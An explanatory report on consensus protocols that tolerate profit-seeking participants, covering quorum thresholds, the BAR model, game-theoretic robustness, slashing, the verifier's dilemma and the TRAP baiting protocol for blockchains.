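# Rational fault tolerance: how consensus thresholds change when some participants seek profit

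## Consensus, quorums and the three kinds of participant

A consensus protocol is a set of rules that lets computers with different owners agree on one record over a network. Companies use such protocols to keep copies of a database identical, and blockchains use them to keep a public ledger without a central bookkeeper. Some of the computers will break down, and some owners will cheat if the record is worth money. The classical theory, from the late 1970s, divides participants into those that follow the rules and those that may do anything. It guarantees agreement over an unreliable network only if fewer than one third of participants are in the second group.

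Rational fault tolerance further divides untrustworthy participants into two groups. Some are broken or malicious and do harm regardless of penalties, while others break the rules only when it is profitable. Penalties can deter only the second group, so a protocol may withstand misbehavior by far more than one third of its participants if enough of them are seeking profit. The limit depends on the voting rule, how much there is to steal, and what the protocol can take away from a thief.

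### Agreement and double spending

Suppose n participants (also called nodes, replicas, players or validators in research papers) maintain a ledger by voting. A customer can try to double spend a coin by signing two payments with it, one to merchant A and one to merchant B. If some participants record the payment to A while others record the payment to B, both merchants hand over their goods, but only one will keep the money.

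To prevent double spending, the participants must solve the consensus problem. *TRAP* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2022) states the problem as three conditions. Agreement means that no two participants who follow the protocol decide different values, so the ledger never confirms both payments. Validity means that the decided value is one that somebody proposed, so a payment to a merchant C that nobody submitted cannot appear. Termination means that everyone who follows the protocol eventually decides, so one of the merchants does get an answer. Agreement is a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens, and termination is a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens. In this report, safety means that no two honest participants decide conflicting values, and liveness means that the protocol keeps reaching decisions. A breach of safety is called a fork,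 because the ledger splits into two branches, and the same coin is valid on both.

Forks have cost people money. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli cite double spends in 2020 of US$70,000 in Bitcoin Gold and US$5.6 million in Ethereum Classic. Both currencies ordered payments by computing power rather than by votes, but the thieves exploited the same kind of failure, in which different people accepted two conflicting histories as final.

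A participant with a Byzantine fault may do anything. It may crash, stay silent, vote for A's payment in one message and for B's in another, or coordinate with other faulty participants to do any of this when it causes the most harm. The name comes from a parable about generals, some of them traitors, who must agree by messenger whether to attack. Below, t is the number of Byzantine participants actually present, which nobody controls. The design bound f, which the designer chooses in advance, is the number of Byzantine participants that a protocol can survive when everyone else is honest.

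How large f can be depends on the network. In a synchronous network, every message arrives within a known time, so a participant who hears nothing by the deadline knows that the sender has failed. An asynchronous network has no such limit, and no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision in it if even one participant may crash. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) defined a model between these two, which nearly all the protocols discussed here assume. In one version, a limit on message delay exists but nobody knows it beforehand. In another, used in *Optimal Flexible Consensus and its Application to Ethereum* (Neu, Sridhar and colleagues, 2023), the network behaves asynchronously until some unknown moment, the global stabilization time, and delivers every message within a known limit afterwards. A protocol can then keep safety at all times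 and make progress during the stable periods, a practical benefit that DISC (2007), a conference on distributed computing, singled out in its prize citation for the 1988 paper.

Partial synchrony is a realistic assumption for the internet, but it helps an attacker. Before the network stabilizes, the attacker can hold back messages between two groups of honest participants for as long as necessary. Each group then sees a plausible vote and cannot tell that the other group exists.

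### Two rules for a voting threshold

Most protocols in this family decide on a value once a quorum, q of the n participants, has signed a vote for it. An honest participant votes at most once per round. The two limits that the rest of the subject builds on follow from these two facts.

Suppose that a single round produces a quorum for A's payment and another for B's. Together the two quorums contain 2q signatures, and only n participants exist to give them. At least 2q − n participants must therefore have signed both. No honest participant does that, so everyone in the overlap belongs to the group that is breaking the rules. Call that group the coalition and its size C. One round of voting can fork only if

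C ≥ 2q − n.

A coalition of that size is also enough if network conditions allow the attack. With n = 101 and q = 81, the rule gives 61. A coalition of 61 leaves 40 honest participants. It shows A's payment to 20 of them and B's to the other 20, then votes for both, so each side counts 61 + 20 = 81 votes. With 60 members, the attack fails because the 41 honest participants split at best into 20 and 21, which leaves one side with 80 votes, one short of the quorum. The rule applies to forks with two branches built in one round. A coalition that wants three or more branches needs more members, and forks built across several rounds follow different arithmetic, discussed with the 60 percent bound.

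The other rule concerns silence. If C participants refuse to vote, only n − C votes remain, and no value can win if this is less than q. A coalition can halt the protocol when

C > n − q.

A quorum cannot exceed the number of participants who are sure to respond, so *Orcaella* (2026), a protocol for systems with both crash and Byzantine faults, counts crashed machines together with silent Byzantine ones. In *Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Malkhi, Nayak and Ren (2019) call the two requirements for quorums quorum intersection (any two quorums share an honest participant) and quorum availability (some quorum contains no Byzantine participant).

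The requirements pull in opposite directions, since a larger quorum makes forks harder and halts easier. A protocol that must survive f Byzantine participants on both counts needs f ≤ 2q − n − 1 for safety and f ≤ n − q for liveness. The liveness condition allows a quorum of at most n − f. Putting that largest quorum into the safety condition gives f ≤ 2(n − f) − n − 1, or

n ≥ 3f + 1.

This classical bound allows f = 33 and q = 67 with 100 participants. In fractions of n, a coalition of at least 2q − 1 can cause a fork, and one larger than 1 − q can cause a halt. Both thresholds equal one third when q = 2/3, so the one-third limit comes from giving equal protection against both failures.

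| Participants n | Quorum q | Smallest coalition that can fork | Smallest coalition that can halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67 | 34 | 34 |
| 100 | 76 | 52 | 25 |
| 101 | 81 | 61 | 21 |
| 101 | 91 | 81 | 11 |

The row with 81 votes out of 101 comes from the setting n = 5f + 1, q = 4f + 1 with f = 20. *SNARE* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh, 2026) works out the limits of safety in this setting. An 80 percent quorum puts the fork threshold at about 60 percent. A coalition of 61 to 80 members can fork, but still needs honest votes on each branch. With 81 members, it is a quorum by itself and can confirm anything without honest votes.

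Voting rules alone could raise the fork threshold to 81, with a quorum of 91, but then 11 silent participants, or 11 machines in one failed data centre, would stop the ledger. More sophisticated voting does not avoid this trade-off. Neu and colleagues recall from earlier impossibility results that every protocol under partial synchrony satisfies 2L + S ≤ 1, where S is the fraction of Byzantine participants under which the protocol stays safe and L is the fraction under which it stays live. A fixed quorum already reaches this limit. With a quorum of four fifths, L is 20 percent and S is 60 percent. Exceeding the limit requires an assumption about what the members of the coalition want.

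Designers still have reasons to move along the line. Neu and colleagues point out that for high-value payments an outage may do less harm than a double spend. They add that safety is lost the first time two records conflict, whereas liveness is lost, by definition, only if the system shuts a transaction out forever, so operators can often recover from an outage by removing the offenders and restarting. They also give an example of why one third can be uncomfortably low. In June 2023 a single organisation, Lido, controlled more than a third of Ethereum's replicas, and a malfunction or a successful deception there could have exceeded the system's tolerance on its own. But a payment system that has stopped is useless, and some users will prefer the balanced setting.

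Quoting a single number f hides this choice, a point that *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* (2026) makes about fault thresholds in general. Four participants with a quorum of three survive one Byzantine fault, and so do five with a quorum of four. The fifth participant leaves f unchanged, but by the overlap rule it raises the size of the smallest coalition that can cause a fork from two to three.

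### Honest, rational, Byzantine

The rules above count coalition members regardless of why they joined. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005) took motives into account in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*. They wanted to build a backup service in which users, such as 30 co-workers or 500 students in a dormitory, store one another's files. Nobody administers all the machines, and every user would like backups without giving up disk space. The older division of participants into correct and faulty did not fit, since nearly everyone had a reason to deviate slightly from the rules.

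The BAR model, named after its classes, has three kinds of participant. Byzantine participants deviate from the protocol arbitrarily, whether or not it benefits them. Altruistic participants follow the protocol even when deviating would pay. Other papers call them correct, and this report calls them honest. Rational participants deviate if and only if this increases their net benefit, which accounts for the costs of computing, storage and bandwidth as well as any threatened fine. Of n participants, t are Byzantine, k are rational and the remaining h = n − k − t are honest. The Byzantine class also includes anyone pursuing an aim that the designer has not modelled, such as a competitor willing to lose money to see the system fail.

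*BAR Primer* (Clement, Li and colleagues, 2008) notes that if rational participants are counted as Byzantine, the total quickly passes the threshold beyond which many problems have no solution. If all 100 participants in a payment network are there for the fees, this cautious count gives t = 100, and the theory provides no useful guarantees.

Aiyer and colleagues could therefore allow every non-Byzantine participant to be rational, but they assumed that rational participants do not collude. They classified any that did as Byzantine, and allowed at most (n − 2)/3 Byzantine participants. This may be reasonable for a dormitory backup service, but for a ledger it leaves out the main danger, because participants can profit by colluding to double spend. In the protocols that follow, a coalition means all k rational and t Byzantine participants acting together, so its size is C = k + t.

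Whether rational participants help or harm a system depends on whom they replace. An honest participant by definition never votes twice, so replacing it with a rational one can only weaken the system. A Byzantine participant might already do anything a rational one would, so replacing it with a rational one cannot weaken the system, and strengthens it if the incentives are right. In a system of 100 participants with a quorum of 67, a conspiracy needs 34 members to fork the ledger. If 40 participants conspire and all are Byzantine, the ledger forks whatever the penalty. If 30 of the 40 are rational and would lose more in penalties than they would gain from the attack, they stay out, leaving only 10 conspirators. By contrast, a system with 10 Byzantine and 90 honest participants is safe without any penalties. If 30 of the honest participants become rational and are each offered a bribe larger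 than the penalty, the conspiracy grows to 40 and forks the ledger. A claim that a protocol tolerates a coalition of a given size is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of its members are rational.

The distinction also loosens the halting rule. Malkhi and colleagues observe that an attacker who breaks safety may gain a double spend, while one who stops the system usually gains nothing and may forfeit service fees. They define alive-but-corrupt participants as those who attack safety whenever they can but otherwise help the protocol run. Both these and Byzantine participants count against safety, but only Byzantine participants count against liveness. In their example, a protocol that uses a 70 percent quorum internally and asks for 80 percent before a client accepts a payment can tolerate 20 percent Byzantine and 30 percent alive-but-corrupt participants. For the single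 quorum of 81 out of 101, the same reasoning allows 20 Byzantine participants and 40 alive-but-corrupt ones.

An alive-but-corrupt participant differs slightly from a rational one in that no penalty deters it from trying to fork the ledger. A guarantee against it therefore doesn't depend on anyone's finances. Rational participants are easier to deter if the designer has judged their payoffs correctly.

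### When following the protocol is in a participant's interest

Game theory gives precise meanings to the idea that nobody gains by cheating. A strategy is a plan for what to do in every situation. A protocol is a recommended strategy for each participant, and a payoff is what a participant ends up with once everyone has played. The concepts below differ in who may deviate from the protocol and in what the others do.

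A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no participant can gain by changing strategy alone. A group may still gain by changing together, as a game in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) shows. Each player picks 0 or 1. If all pick 0, each gets 1. If exactly two pick 1, those two get 2 each and the others get nothing. In every other case, everyone gets nothing. All picking 0 is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switches alone gets nothing, yet any two players who agree to switch double their payoff. Double voting has the same structure, since one participant who signs both payments achieves nothing alone, but 61 who do it together can rob the merchants.

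A dominant strategy is best for a participant whatever the others do, so the participant doesn't have to predict their choices. It is strictly dominant if it is always better than every alternative. Betrayal is strictly dominant in the prisoner's dilemma, where, with Halpern's payoffs, it yields 5 instead of 3 if the partner stays loyal and avoids a loss of 5 if the partner betrays. Dominance matters for protocols that pay coalition members to inform on one another, because members may all refuse an offer that is attractive only when others also accept it.

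A protocol is incentive-compatible if following it exactly is in the interest of every rational participant. In the backup service, for example, users refuse service to anyone who fails to send an expected message, so sending it is in a user's interest. Aiyer and colleagues distinguish this from a weaker property they call BAR tolerance, which allows rational participants to deviate from the protocol as long as safety and liveness hold under every deviation they would want to make.

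A protocol that tolerates Byzantine faults is not necessarily incentive compatible. Clement and colleagues examine the Dolev–Strong protocol, a classic method for broadcasting one value under synchrony, and assume that each message slightly reduces a participant's utility. A rational participant then does better by forwarding the value to only as many others as safety requires, assuming that an honest one among them will forward it to the rest. This is harmless if one participant does it, but if all of them do, two participants who are not Byzantine can end up with different values.

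*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) defines stronger notions of equilibrium that account for coalitions. An equilibrium is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k participants can gain by changing strategy together; a Nash equilibrium is the case k = 1. In Halpern's example, participants sit at a bargaining table. If everyone stays, each gets 2, and if anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get nothing. No coalition of any size gains by leaving, so staying is k-resilient for every k.

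In the same example, resilience does not protect the players who stay at the table. If one player walks out, from confusion or spite, all the others get nothing. A strategy is t-immune if participants who follow it are no worse off when up to t others behave arbitrarily. Staying at the table is not even 1-immune. A vote among 100 with a quorum of 67 is 33-immune, since 33 silent or lying participants can neither fork the ledger nor stop it. Resilience concerns the payoffs of participants who deviate, while immunity concerns the payoffs of everyone else. Abraham and colleagues wanted immunity because some people in a large system will always have motives that the designer did not foresee. They mention the file-sharing network Gnutella, where almost 70 percent of users shared nothing, as expected of self-interested users, but the top 1 percent of sharing hosts gave nearly half of all responses.

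The combined notion, (k,t)-robustness, is the one that most results on rational consensus use. Let K be any group of at most k rational participants and T any separate group of at most t Byzantine ones. Write u(x, y, z) for the payoff of a member of K when the bystanders play x, K plays y and T plays z, and let σ be the protocol. The protocol is (k,t)-robust if

u(σ, σ, τ) ≥ u(σ, φ, τ)

for every plan φ that K might adopt and every behaviour τ of T. In words, K gains nothing by deviating even with the help of T. One round of voting with q = 81 and n = 101 is (40,20)-robust against double spending, so long as voting costs nothing, because 60 conspirators cannot fork it and so have nothing to share. Papers often write ε-(k,t)-robust, where ε is a tiny allowance for the chance that somebody breaks the cryptography.

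Abraham and colleagues require that no member of K gains, since one participant may control the others or pay them off. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli call this strong robustness; ordinary robustness requires only that at least one member fails to gain. If a ringleader profits while the accomplices break even, the strong version is violated but the ordinary one is satisfied. Clement and colleagues cite their earlier result that only trivial fault-tolerant systems can be (k,t)-robust if sending messages reduces utility at all. The robustness theorems for ledgers avoid this by assuming that messages and computation don't reduce utility, which is easier to defend when a fork puts millions at stake than in ordinary operation.

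### Proofs of fraud, deposits and slashing

Penalties need evidence that a third party can check, which digital signatures provide. If a participant signs a vote for A's payment and a vote for B's in the same round, the two messages together prove fraud. Anyone with the participant's public key can verify them, and nobody can forge them against an honest participant, who never signs both. Aiyer and colleagues describe the same method in the backup service, where a user signs a promise to store a file and later signs a reply containing the wrong data, a pair they liken to a signed confession.

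The overlap rule now helps the defenders, because a fork in one round leaves two sets of q signatures with at least 2q − n names in both. If a quorum is 81 votes out of 101, the merchants who compare their records can identify at least 61 culprits. A protocol is accountable if, after every disagreement, all honest participants eventually obtain proofs against more than f others.

In a dormitory, exposure may be punishment enough, but the owners of machines in an open network may be anonymous, so the protocol requires each participant to lock up a deposit before it may vote. If someone then submits a valid proof that a participant committed fraud, the protocol confiscates that participant's deposit, a penalty called slashing. Suppose a fork would bring the coalition 6.1 million dollars, shared equally among 61 rational members, so that each gains 100,000. A deposit above that sum deters them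 if confiscation is certain, but if confiscation succeeds only half the time, the deposit must exceed 200,000. All 101 participants have to lock up that much because nobody knows beforehand who will cheat. This is expensive, which explains the interest in protocols that work with smaller deposits.

The assumption that punishment is certain is a strong one. Proof of the attack exists only once messages from both sides of the fork reach the same participant, and under partial synchrony an attacker can delay those messages. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli illustrate this with a version of the generals' parable in which the bribed general is already enjoying the money in Constantinople when the others trace the betrayal. Deposits must stay locked for longer than such a delay, and someone must still be able to confiscate them, which is doubtful when the coalition runs the ledger.

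Slashing also requires signed evidence of misbehavior. A participant that votes twice provides this evidence by signing both votes, but one that skips its work to save the cost of doing it leaves none. If a vote fails to arrive, the recipient may accuse the sender of withholding it, but a third party cannot verify the accusation. Under partial synchrony, even the recipient cannot tell whether the sender withheld the vote or the network was slow.

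## Rational participants who save effort: reliable broadcast and committee voting

A participant can weaken a protocol by saving effort, even if it has no wish to steal anything. Sending messages uses bandwidth and checking transactions uses computing time, so a rational participant skips any work that doesn't affect its reward. The participants in this section don't form coalitions, and they gain nothing from a fork, a halt or censorship. But if enough of them skip work at the same time, a protocol can fail with far fewer Byzantine participants than it was designed to tolerate.

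### A broadcast in which every message has a price

The Dolev–Strong protocol, which Clement and colleagues found not to be incentive-compatible when sending messages takes effort, solves terminating reliable broadcast. In this problem, one participant, the leader, sends a value to all the others. At the end, all non-Byzantine participants must deliver (accept as final) the same result, either a value signed by the leader or "sender faulty". The network is synchronous, nobody can forge a signature, and participants take turns as leader in an endless series of broadcasts.

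With a design bound of f, each broadcast takes f + 1 rounds:

1. The leader signs a value and sends it to everyone.
2. In each later round, a participant that has just received a new value adds its own signature and forwards the message to everyone who has not yet signed that value, as far as it knows. A message that arrives in round i counts only if it carries i different signatures, starting with the leader's.
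3. Nobody forwards more than two values, because two values signed by the leader already prove that the leader cheated.
4. After round f + 1, a participant that has seen exactly one value delivers it. A participant that has seen none, or more than one, delivers "sender faulty".

The growing chain of signatures prevents Byzantine participants from revealing a value to only a few others in the final round. A message in that round needs f + 1 signatures, so at least one signer is not Byzantine, and that signer has already forwarded the value to everyone.

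A participant that knows of s others who already have the value can save messages by forwarding it to only f + 1 − s more. At least f + 1 others then have it, and since at most f of them are Byzantine, at least one will forward it to everybody else. With 100 participants and f = 33, this shortcut reduces the messages that an ordinary participant sends under a non-Byzantine leader from 98 to 33. A participant that takes the shortcut alone keeps its full benefit while sending about a third as many messages, so the protocol is not a Nash equilibrium.

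A small example shows how agreement breaks when every rational participant takes the shortcut. The protocol is designed to tolerate two Byzantine participants (f = 2), and there are two among the five here. The other three, Anna, Ben and Clara, are rational. Anna leads and sends a payment to three others, who happen to be Ben and the two Byzantine participants. Ben sees Anna's signature, works out that two more recipients are enough, and happens to choose the same two Byzantine participants, who stay silent. After three rounds Anna and Ben deliver the payment, while Clara, who has received nothing, delivers "sender faulty". Clement, Napper and colleagues show in *A Theory of BAR Games* that this can happen in every broadcast of the series, in which case nobody receives any benefit.

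The Dolev–Strong protocol is (k,t)-robust if messages are free. If messages have a cost, no protocol is (k,t)-robust, assuming that any participant may crash and that some communication is necessary. To see why, suppose a protocol tells Anna to send Ben a message. Robustness requires that Anna cannot do better by deviating, whatever the Byzantine participants do. But Ben may be Byzantine and have crashed, in which case the message is wasted and Anna would do better not to send it.

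Clement and colleagues therefore settle for a weaker requirement. Each rational participant judges a plan by its worst outcome over all possible sets of Byzantine participants and everything they might do. The protocol is an equilibrium if no rational participant can improve that worst outcome by changing only their own plan.

### Making silence expensive

In the repaired protocol, Just TRB, every participant must send exactly two value messages to every other participant in each broadcast, adding dummy messages if it has fewer values to forward. Sending a dummy takes as much effort as sending a real message, so substituting one saves nothing. If a participant has received fewer than two messages from someone by the deadline, it retaliates by shunning the sender, which means never sending it anything again.

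Shunning also lets a participant cut off a well-behaved neighbour merely to send fewer messages. Just TRB removes this incentive with penance messages. Anyone who receives no value from the leader in the first round must send an extra message, padded to a prescribed size, to everyone it still deals with, in that broadcast and every later one under the same leader. A neighbour shunned without cause stops sending to the offender, who must then send penance messages each time that neighbour leads.

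The protocol sizes the penance to cancel the saving. Suppose ten participants each lead one broadcast and each value message costs 1. A compliant participant sends 2 messages to each of the 9 others in every broadcast, which costs 180 over the ten broadcasts. If it drops one neighbour, its value messages cost 160, but it owes a penance to each of the remaining eight. The formula for the first penance, 2n/(n − 2), gives 2.5 for n = 10, so the eight penances cost 20 and bring the total back to 180.

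A participant could also stop sending altogether. Let b be the benefit of a successful broadcast, β the leader's extra benefit for getting its own value delivered, and M the cost of complying through n broadcasts. Compliance is an equilibrium if

β + (n − 1)b ≥ M.

A participant that stops sending messages saves M but loses the benefit of every broadcast led by others and the bonus for leading its own. In the example, M = 180, so without a leader's bonus, each broadcast must be worth at least 20 messages to each participant.

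Clement and colleagues prove the result for up to n − 1 Byzantine participants out of n. This is far above one third because the model assumes signatures and a known limit on message delay. Under partial synchrony, one late message could lead two compliant participants to shun each other forever. The proof also covers only one deviating participant at a time, and it counts the resources used for messages but not for storage or computation, though computation is the larger burden for many ledgers.

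### A committee that has to check its blocks

*Rational vs Byzantine Players in Consensus-based Blockchains* (Amoussou-Guenou, Biais and colleagues, 2020) adds the cost of checking blocks. A committee of n members, t of them Byzantine and the rest rational, must add one block of transactions to a ledger. The members take turns proposing. In each round, every member decides whether to check the proposed block, which costs c_check, and whether to vote for it, which costs c_send. If the block collects q votes, the committee accepts it and everyone who voted for it earns a reward R. If an accepted block turns out to be invalid, for instance because it spends money that does not exist, each rational member loses κ. These values satisfy κ > R > c_check > c_send.

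Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues assume that Byzantine members propose invalid blocks and vote only for invalid ones, and conjecture that this is the most harmful behaviour available. In their model, all members receive the same messages on time, so the committee never forks. It can fail only by accepting an invalid block or by accepting no block.

In an example committee of ten, two members are Byzantine, the quorum is six, R = 10, c_check = 2, c_send = 1 and κ = 50. If the other eight were honest, the committee would accept every valid block and reject every invalid one, because the two Byzantine members can neither reach six votes nor prevent the other eight from doing so. If the other eight are rational instead, the committee has at least three equilibria.

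| What the rational members do | Valid block | Invalid block | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks or votes | rejected | rejected | 0 |
| Everyone votes without checking | accepted | accepted | −1 |
| Members 1–7 check, members 8–10 vote without checking | accepted | rejected | 6.6 for members who check, 8.8 for the others |

If nobody else votes, a member who votes bears a cost of 1, and a valid block is still five votes short of the quorum. So nobody votes, and the ledger stops.

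When everyone votes without checking, the first proposer is Byzantine with probability 2/10, so each member's expected payoff is 10 − 1 − 0.2 × 50 = −1. No member can do better by changing strategy alone. A member who abstains gives up the reward and still suffers from invalid blocks, for an expected payoff of −10. A member who checks, and votes only for valid blocks, expects −2 + 0.8 × 9 − 10 = −4.8. Checking does not stop an invalid block, because the other nine votes are enough to pass it. Raising the quorum would let a lone checker stop one only if the committee required unanimity.

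An earlier version of the work, *Rationals vs Byzantines in Consensus-based Blockchains* (Amoussou-Guenou, Biais and colleagues, 2019), found blind voting only where t ≥ q, so that the Byzantine members could pass invalid blocks by themselves. The 2020 result is more worrying for designers because it applies to committees whose quorum is well above the number of Byzantine members.

The equilibrium in the last row holds because each checker gains by checking. An invalid block can collect five votes, two Byzantine and three blind. If one checker also votes blindly, the total may reach six, and everyone loses 50. A checker who skips the check in the first round saves 2, but their expected payoff falls from 6.6 to about 4.0. If the committee rejects two blocks in a row, the members can infer that both proposers were Byzantine, so in the third round everyone votes without checking.

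This arrangement requires the members to know how many of them are Byzantine. If three are Byzantine instead of two, and all three are among the first seven, an invalid block gets 3 + 3 = 6 votes and passes.

### The verifier's dilemma

The committee faces the verifier's dilemma. Checking benefits everyone but takes effort, so each participant hopes that someone else will do it. Reynouard, Laraki and Gorelkina (2024), in *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design*, analyse this dilemma in a voting protocol with Byzantine, rational and honest participants. They use a worst-case equilibrium like the one in the BAR primer and call it globally stable if it holds for every number of Byzantine and rational participants up to stated limits. The designer of an open network needs this stability because nobody knows how many participants of each type there are.

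Honest checking almost never passes even the basic test. If everyone who is not Byzantine checks, an invalid block receives t votes, and one careless vote changes the result only if t = q − 1. With 100 participants and a quorum of 67, t would have to be 66, but valid blocks can pass only if t is at most 33, so no value of t makes checking worthwhile. Blind voting, by contrast, is globally stable. Reynouard and colleagues trace this to a conflict between two fields: engineers try to make sure that no single participant matters, but a rational participant contributes to the common good only if its own action matters.

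Some free-riding is harmless, because an invalid block passes only when the Byzantine participants and the blind voters together form a quorum (k + t ≥ q). With 101 participants and a quorum of 81, one Byzantine proposer and 80 blind voters are enough. The blind voters have not coordinated with the proposer or each other, but the result is the same as if all 81 had formed a coalition. Slashing for double votes doesn't deter blind voters, since each signs only one vote.

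However, a blind vote for an invalid block leaves evidence in the block and the signed vote. Reynouard and colleagues first add a fine for such votes. The fine deters blind voting if invalid blocks are likely enough, which requires the Byzantine share t/n to be at least the cost of checking divided by the fine. If checking costs 2 and the fine is 1,000, one Byzantine participant in 500 is enough. With no Byzantine participants, every block is valid, so nobody is fined and blind voting is again the best choice.

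They therefore add trap blocks. A proposer occasionally draws a secret right to propose an invalid block, waits for the votes, and then reveals the secret. The proposer collects the usual reward, and everyone who voted for the block pays the fine. Blind voting stops being an equilibrium if the share of trap blocks exceeds

(reward for voting + cost of checking) / fine.

With a reward of 10 and the same cost and fine, this comes to 1.2 percent of blocks. Honest checking is then globally stable if t ≤ n − q.

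Other work also suggests that participants check less when there is nothing to find. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), which concerns proofs that a computer has trained a machine-learning model, states a theorem that no verification mechanism has an equilibrium in which the prover and verifiers are all honest with certainty. Verifiers gain nothing by checking a prover who never cheats, but if they all stop checking, cheating becomes profitable. Trap blocks avoid this because some blocks are invalid even when every proposer follows the rules. In simulations of Ethereum, *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) found that the temptation to skip verification grows as invalid transactions become rarer, and is stronger for small miners than for large ones.

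Trap blocks do not eliminate the equilibrium in which nobody votes. A fine for silence would also penalize honest participants whose connections had failed. Rational participants cannot reliably police one another either. The conference version by Reynouard, Gorelkina and Laraki (2024) considers a scheme in which participants punish free-riding by temporarily blocking the chain, but notes that Byzantine participants could trigger the punishment at will by posing as free-riders.

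How much of this happens in practice depends on how many participants are rational. Reynouard and colleagues say that most users of existing blockchains are honest, and an operator who runs the standard software checks blocks by default. But Clement and colleagues note that an operator can switch from obedient to rational in a few clicks by installing a modified program.

### Rational nodes that fear the worst

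Rational participants may also hold back because they fear being deceived. *An Economic Model of Consensus on Distributed Ledgers* (Halaburda, He and Li, 2021) studies this fear in a model where sending and checking messages are free. A randomly chosen leader sends a message, the other nodes forward it to one another, and each then decides whether to commit it to its own ledger. A node that commits earns R if practically all rational nodes commit too, and loses c if they do not. A node that does not commit gets nothing. The nodes assign no probabilities to what Byzantine nodes will do and judge each choice by its worst possible outcome.

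One equilibrium always exists in which nobody ever commits, because a node that expects the others to hold back would only incur the penalty. For consensus to be possible as well, the reward must be large enough. The leader is Byzantine with probability t/n, and in the worst case it then tricks a node into committing alone. An equilibrium in which rational leaders message everyone therefore requires

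(n − t)R ≥ tc.

With 20 Byzantine nodes out of 100, the penalty can be at most four times the reward.

Even this equilibrium disappears if each message has a small chance of being lost. When rational leaders always message everyone, a node that hears nothing from the leader concludes that the leader is Byzantine and refuses to commit. If messages can be lost, some nodes will always hear nothing, and their refusal prevents consensus for the rest. Other equilibria survive, in which rational leaders deliberately leave some nodes out, so a missing message no longer proves that the leader is Byzantine. Both the nodes that heard from the leader and those that did not must then be willing to commit, which is easiest when about half hear directly. If at least half of all messages get through, the requirement becomes (n − t)R ≥ 2tc, and the largest penalty in the example falls from four times the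 reward to twice the reward.

A higher penalty therefore makes consensus harder to reach in this model, and if the penalty is unlimited, nobody commits. This penalty falls on nodes that were deceived, unlike slashing and the fine for blind votes, which punish participants for signing something they should not have.

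## TRAP: tolerating coalitions up to one half by rewarding betrayal

With deposits alone, proofs of fraud may arrive after the coalition has spent the money. TRAP (Tackling Rational Agreement through Persuasion) gets the proofs earlier by paying a coalition member for them. A rational participant may join the conspiracy, collect signatures that incriminate the others, and expose them for a reward before the fork is final. The protocol's designers, Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, call this baiting. With the usual two-thirds quorum, baiting raises the largest coalition a ledger can withstand from just under one third of participants to just under one half.

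### The problem and the payoffs

TRAP's design bound, t0, is ⌈n/3⌉ − 1, and its quorum is n − t0. With 100 participants, t0 = 33 and the quorum is 67. A protocol solves the rational agreement problem if it reaches consensus despite any t0 Byzantine participants and is ε-(k,t)-robust for some mixed coalition of at least n/3 members, which is more than the classical limit allows.

TRAP solves the problem when

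n > max(3k/2 + 3t, 2(k + t)).

The term 2(k + t) keeps the coalition below half of the participants. The term 3k/2 + 3t gives a Byzantine member twice the weight of a rational one, and it is stricter when more than a third of the coalition is Byzantine. The running example below has 100 participants: 15 Byzantine, 30 rational and 55 honest. Both terms equal 90, which is less than 100, so the coalition of 45 is within the bound.

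Let G be the most that the coalition can take by forking the ledger. In a payment system, this is the sum of all the payments up for decision. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli assume that the Byzantine members give away their part of the loot, so each rational member receives G/k. Every participant locks up a deposit L beforehand, and the protocol offers a reward R for exposing a coalition. A rational participant can then end up with one of these payoffs:

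| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| The participants agree, and nobody attacks | a small positive amount |
| It joins a coalition, and the fork succeeds | G/k |
| It joins a coalition and is one of m members who bait | R with probability 1/m, otherwise −L |
| It joins a coalition and stays loyal, but others bait | −L or worse |
| The protocol never decides, or somebody else's fork robs it | negative |

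Rational participants in this model want to steal but don't want to halt the ledger, and messages and computation are free. The model also favors attackers by letting coalition members know who is Byzantine, rational or honest, while everyone else knows only the limits on k and t.

The analysis covers forks with two branches, because a coalition below one half cannot create three. If 49 participants conspire, they can divide the 51 honest ones into three groups of 17, but each branch then has only 49 + 17 = 66 votes.

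### From predecision to decision

TRAP starts with accountable consensus. *ZLB, a Blockchain Tolerating Colluding Majorities* (2023) defines this as consensus that eventually exposes at least n/3 culprits after a disagreement. TRAP works with any accountable protocol, but its designers suggest Polygraph, which attaches a certificate of signed votes to each result.

By the overlap rule, two conflicting certificates from the same voting round are enough to prove at least t0 + 1 participants guilty. When the certificates come from different rounds, identifying the guilty participants takes more work because many sequences of events can produce the conflict. *BFT Protocol Forensics* (2020) shows this for PBFT, a widely copied consensus protocol from 1999.

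In the example, the coalition waits for a period when it can delay messages. It shows a payment to merchant A to 27 honest participants and a conflicting payment to merchant B to the other 28, and signs votes for both. The two sides count 72 and 73 votes, and each accepts its payment. In an ordinary protocol, the double spend would now be complete. In TRAP, the result of this stage is only a predecision, and the merchants keep their goods until a further stage, called Byzantine Fault Tolerant Commit-Reveal, turns it into a decision:

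1. **Commit.** Each participant encrypts a message and broadcasts it. The message normally holds a hash, or short fingerprint, of the participant's predecision. A baiter encrypts its proofs of fraud instead.
2. **List.** A participant that has received 67 encrypted commitments broadcasts a list of them.
3. **Reveal.** A participant that has received 67 lists broadcasts the key to its own commitment.
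4. **Count.** If 67 decrypted commitments contain the hash of a participant's own predecision, it decides that value. If a commitment contains valid proofs of fraud, the participant sets aside the messages of the proven fraudsters, waits for 34 decrypted messages from others and joins a vote on the reward.
5. **Settle.** The participants draw one baiter at random and pay it the reward. They slash all the other proven fraudsters, including the baiters who lost the draw. They then choose between the two predecisions by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, or merge them if the application allows it.

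Steps 1 and 2 use reliable broadcast, a procedure that stops a sender from getting different honest participants to accept different messages, as long as fewer than a third of all participants misbehave.

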